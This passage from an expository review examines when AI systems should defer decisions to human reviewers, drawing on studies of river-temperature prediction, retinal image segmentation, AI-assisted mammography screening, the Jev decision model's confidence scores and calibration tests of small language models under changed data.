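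The detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so EcoTrust sent every day to a person. With perfect reviewers, this had a cost of 1 a day, the lowest of any policy at eight stations. A version of learning to defer had a lower cost at the other two, Clearwater and Snake. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to a person and never had the lowest cost, because the model's confidence stayed high even though it made many errors.

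This is good evidence for a fallback that an operator sets in advance. The fallback worked from the first day at a new station, without local labels, and added little to the cost of errors at the original station. Across the detector settings that the researchers tried, it flagged between 1.2% and 16.6% of days at The Dalles, and the cost there stayed between 0.565 and 0.593.

But a rule to review everything at any new station would have given the same result. The detector treated a station where the model was wrong on a third of days just like one where it was wrong on four-fifths, and it didn't help choose which days to check first. When the researchers had each method select exactly half the days for review, with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, the average cost was 1.773 for EcoTrust and 1.778 for Chow's rule, compared with 1.865 for no review. With 30% of days reviewed, a version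 of learning to defer had the lowest average cost, 1.694.

Full review is also much less attractive when reviewers make mistakes. If one day in five is too warm and reviewers are right 95% of the time, it costs

1 + 0.05 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 3) = 2.12

a day instead of 1. A station that needs full review needs local calibration as well, as Yu and colleagues say, before anyone relies on the system there for long.

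The weather, river flow and temperatures were real, but the reviewers were simulated. They had the same chance of error on every day, while real reviewers would probably do worse on the difficult days. The costs were also illustrative. With the cost of a miss set at 5 instead of 100, EcoTrust had a slightly higher cost than the model alone (0.275 against 0.268). The task was also fairly easy, since a model that used only the month was right on 94.1% of days.

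### Blood vessels in the eye

A system that reads medical images can defer part of a case to a person. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied a network that marks each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, and compared ways to choose which pixels a person should check.

The uncertainty estimate came from one of two methods. In the first, the network processes the same image 30 times with some of its parts switched off at random. In the second, called test-time augmentation, it processes six flipped or rotated copies of the image. The program then reverses the flips and rotations in the results and measures how much the results differ at each pixel. Flipping or rotating an image doesn't change which structures are vessels, so a difference suggests an error.

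The second source was better at separating wrong pixels from right ones (AUROC 0.881 against 0.722) and about three times as fast. With a separate threshold for each image, it reduced errors by about 80% while deferring 25% of pixels. Another rule multiplied a pixel's uncertainty by one minus the network's confidence, so it mainly deferred pixels that were both unstable and close to 50% confidence. It reduced errors by 55% while deferring only 12% of pixels. With the same network and images, the worst combination of estimate and rule achieved less than a third of the best reduction.

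The 80% is the fall in the error rate among the pixels that the system kept. If 1,000 of 10,000 pixels are wrong, the error rate is 10%. If the system then defers 2,500 pixels and the rate among the other 7,500 is 2%, 150 errors remain there and the other 850 are among the deferred pixels. Nobody corrected those pixels, and the measure does not depend on whether a person could. In an image of 500 by 500 pixels, a quarter is 62,500 pixels, often scattered along the edges of thin vessels. Maganti acknowledges that such fragmented maps may be impractical to review. A clinic would probably need to group the pixels into regions, which would save less review work.

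Temperature scaling did not improve deferral, but Maganti's conclusion that calibration is the wrong target for deferral is too broad. The network's calibration error was already low, at about 0.04, so there was little to correct. The test also deferred preset shares of pixels instead of weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a review.

The ranking carried over to two other sets of retinal images. The AUROC stayed above 0.83, though the overlap between predicted and true vessels (the Dice score) fell by 6.5 points. The satellite classifiers did worse under heavy cloud, but the change here was much milder because the images were still retinal photographs, just from different collections.

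### Mammograms that AI reads alone

In Dutch breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested what would have happened if an AI system had decided cases when its uncertainty was low and two radiologists had read the rest as usual. The test, described in the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screenings.

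The system gives each examination a score for the probability of cancer and a separate estimate of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the images. Otherwise, whether the woman comes back for further tests depends only on the score. The researchers set the thresholds for uncertainty and for the score on half the data and tested them on the other half.

| Measure | Two radiologists for everyone | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise |
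|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.7 |

The uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI system's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it rated as certain and 0.87 on the others. Among the certain examinations, it found 85.4% of cancers and the two radiologists found 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system would have missed one cancer found at screening while rating its result as highly certain. It was an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about it.

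*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* also reports that if the AI system had read every examination alone, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers, more than twice as many women as the radiologists recalled. Under a simpler scheme that sent only the highest-scoring examinations to radiologists and cleared the rest, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of examinations.

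The uncertainty estimate may explain only part of the difference in the second comparison. The best of the eight estimates that the researchers tried was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest at a probability of 50%, so deferring high-entropy cases is close to Chow's rule with two thresholds. The simpler scheme had one threshold and never let the AI system recall anyone, so the system could not find cancers by itself to offset those it missed.

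These results come from a replay of old records. The radiologists had read the images years earlier, in an ordinary mix of cases, and might read differently if they saw only the uncertain ones. The researchers did not measure reading time, and uncertain examinations may well take longer than average, so 38% fewer examinations need not mean 38% less work. The images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The AI system would have made about a fifth of the recalls without a radiologist, and Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

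A trial can answer some of these questions because it changes what happens to patients. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

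The Swedish trial is much stronger evidence about AI in screening than the Dutch replay, but it tested a different rule. Two radiologists read each examination with a high AI risk score, and one read each of the others. A radiologist therefore read even the examinations with confidently low scores, and those with confidently high scores got more human attention instead of less. The trial supports using AI to direct radiologists' time, but it gives no direct evidence that a system can safely leave radiologists out when it is certain.

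### Jev, a model sold for its probabilities

Software companies now sell models made for this kind of routing. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which takes some information and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns an answer, a probability for each option and a confidence score. It writes no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" among its recommended patterns. Other companies soon followed. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes a decision model from Microsoft, and *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) mentions products from Cloudflare and OpenAI.

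An operator who wants to use Chow's rule with Jev should first notice that the confidence score is not the chance of being right. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula for a choice among K options:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

The confidence score is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A probability of 90% gives a score of 0.80 on a yes-or-no question, but with 77 options a score of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of only about 80%. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the system should hand over cases where its highest probability is below 90%, so a score threshold of 0.80 is right for yes-or-no questions and too low for 77 options. Applying the rule directly to the probabilities is simpler.

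Almeida explains the claim that Jev is calibrated with the phrase "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking ability, not whether the probabilities are accurate. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that TypeSafe trains the probabilities to match outcomes. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading models. This comparison measures agreement with those models, not correctness.

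The audit also reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, and that a few answers change when someone sends the same question again (4 of 510 in one test). *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used Jev to code police reports of road crashes, found nothing in the documentation about the probabilities' precision. Steps of 0.01 are fine enough for most routing but too coarse if an error costs more than 100 times as much as a review, because every answer above the threshold then has the same stated probability, 1.00.

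Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, reports a small test by one software company. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 1.0, and on 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. If independent tests confirm the first figure and one error is as bad as 100 reviews, accepting one of Jev's most confident answers is on average as bad as 2.5 reviews, so a person should check all of them. If an error is only as bad as ten reviews, the same answers would be safe to accept. The test covered one task, so it is mainly a reason for an operator to run a similar one.

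Researchers have also tried passing Jev's doubtful answers to a larger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this for judging other models' answers, using the probability of Jev's verdict as the measure of Jev's confidence. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reviews this and related work and reports that the gains depend on the task and on the larger model. The gains were weaker for answers with a deliberately misleading style, and in one grading task Jev and the larger models tended to make the same errors.

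### Decision models on unfamiliar tasks

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such models when the task changes, using ten kinds of changed data. It tested small open language models, not Jev itself, but ran them in the same way, by listing numbered options and reading off the probability the model gives to each number.

The models did worst when choosing from long lists of unfamiliar options. Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two main models, was right on 91.1% of familiar questions but only 55.4% of banking messages with 77 possible topics, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.084 to 0.400. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 73.3% to 18.4%. Further training on familiar tasks, followed by temperature scaling, cut the smaller model's average ECE on changed data from 0.289 to 0.087. Its accuracy on banking messages hardly improved,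 so it was still usually wrong, but with lower confidence.

The researchers then tried to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. They started with a strict threshold and loosened it step by step, as long as they could be 90% confident, based on labelled cases, that the error rate was below the target. These cases came from the familiar tasks and from two others that served as examples of change. The table compares two confidence scores under this procedure, along with conformal prediction sets, where the model answers only if the set contains a single option. The researchers tested each method 27 times, once for each combination of nine kinds of changed data and three training runs.

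| Model and method | Questions answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| 0.6B, learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
| 0.6B, conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| 4B, highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| 4B, learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| 4B, conformal sets | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The richer score did better than plain confidence here but worse on the Columbia River. The scores in this test ranked errors almost equally well, so ranking cannot explain the richer score's advantage. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. The learned score takes into account the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. The river model did not have this problem because it always chose between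 the same two answers. In both studies, the results depended on how closely the estimated risk near the threshold matched the real risk.

The method's other main idea was to use a stricter threshold for inputs far from familiar data, but this rarely changed a decision. Distance alone ranked errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. In the river study, too, distance identified new stations but did not help predict which days the model would get wrong. Applying the stricter threshold to every input led to fewer tests above the target (three and two of 27), but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and say that it needs confirmation.

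With a target error rate of 5% instead of 10%, the full method failed to certify any threshold in most runs and answered almost nothing. Certifying an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes at least 45 labelled answers, even if none of them is wrong.

On the hardest tasks, the banking messages and a set of financial news posts, no confidence threshold would have made the smaller model reliable. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, between 30% and 60% were wrong.

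A change in the mix of cases was easier to detect. A simple test compared how often the model gave each answer in the last 50 decisions with how often it gave that answer before. The test caught 95% to 99% of the changes in mix that detectors based on confidence or distance missed. The researchers had set it to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of unchanged streams.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the right answer from the list. With either model, the full method abstained on only about 40% of these questions. As with the car park in the satellite example, no option fitted, but one often looked much better than the others. In another test, half the requests matched none of 15 listed topics, but the list included "none of the above". Without extra training, Qwen3-4B was right on 86.8% of these, only about four points below its accuracy on familiar tasks. Adding such an option to every list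 takes almost no work, and a program can send each case given that answer to a person.
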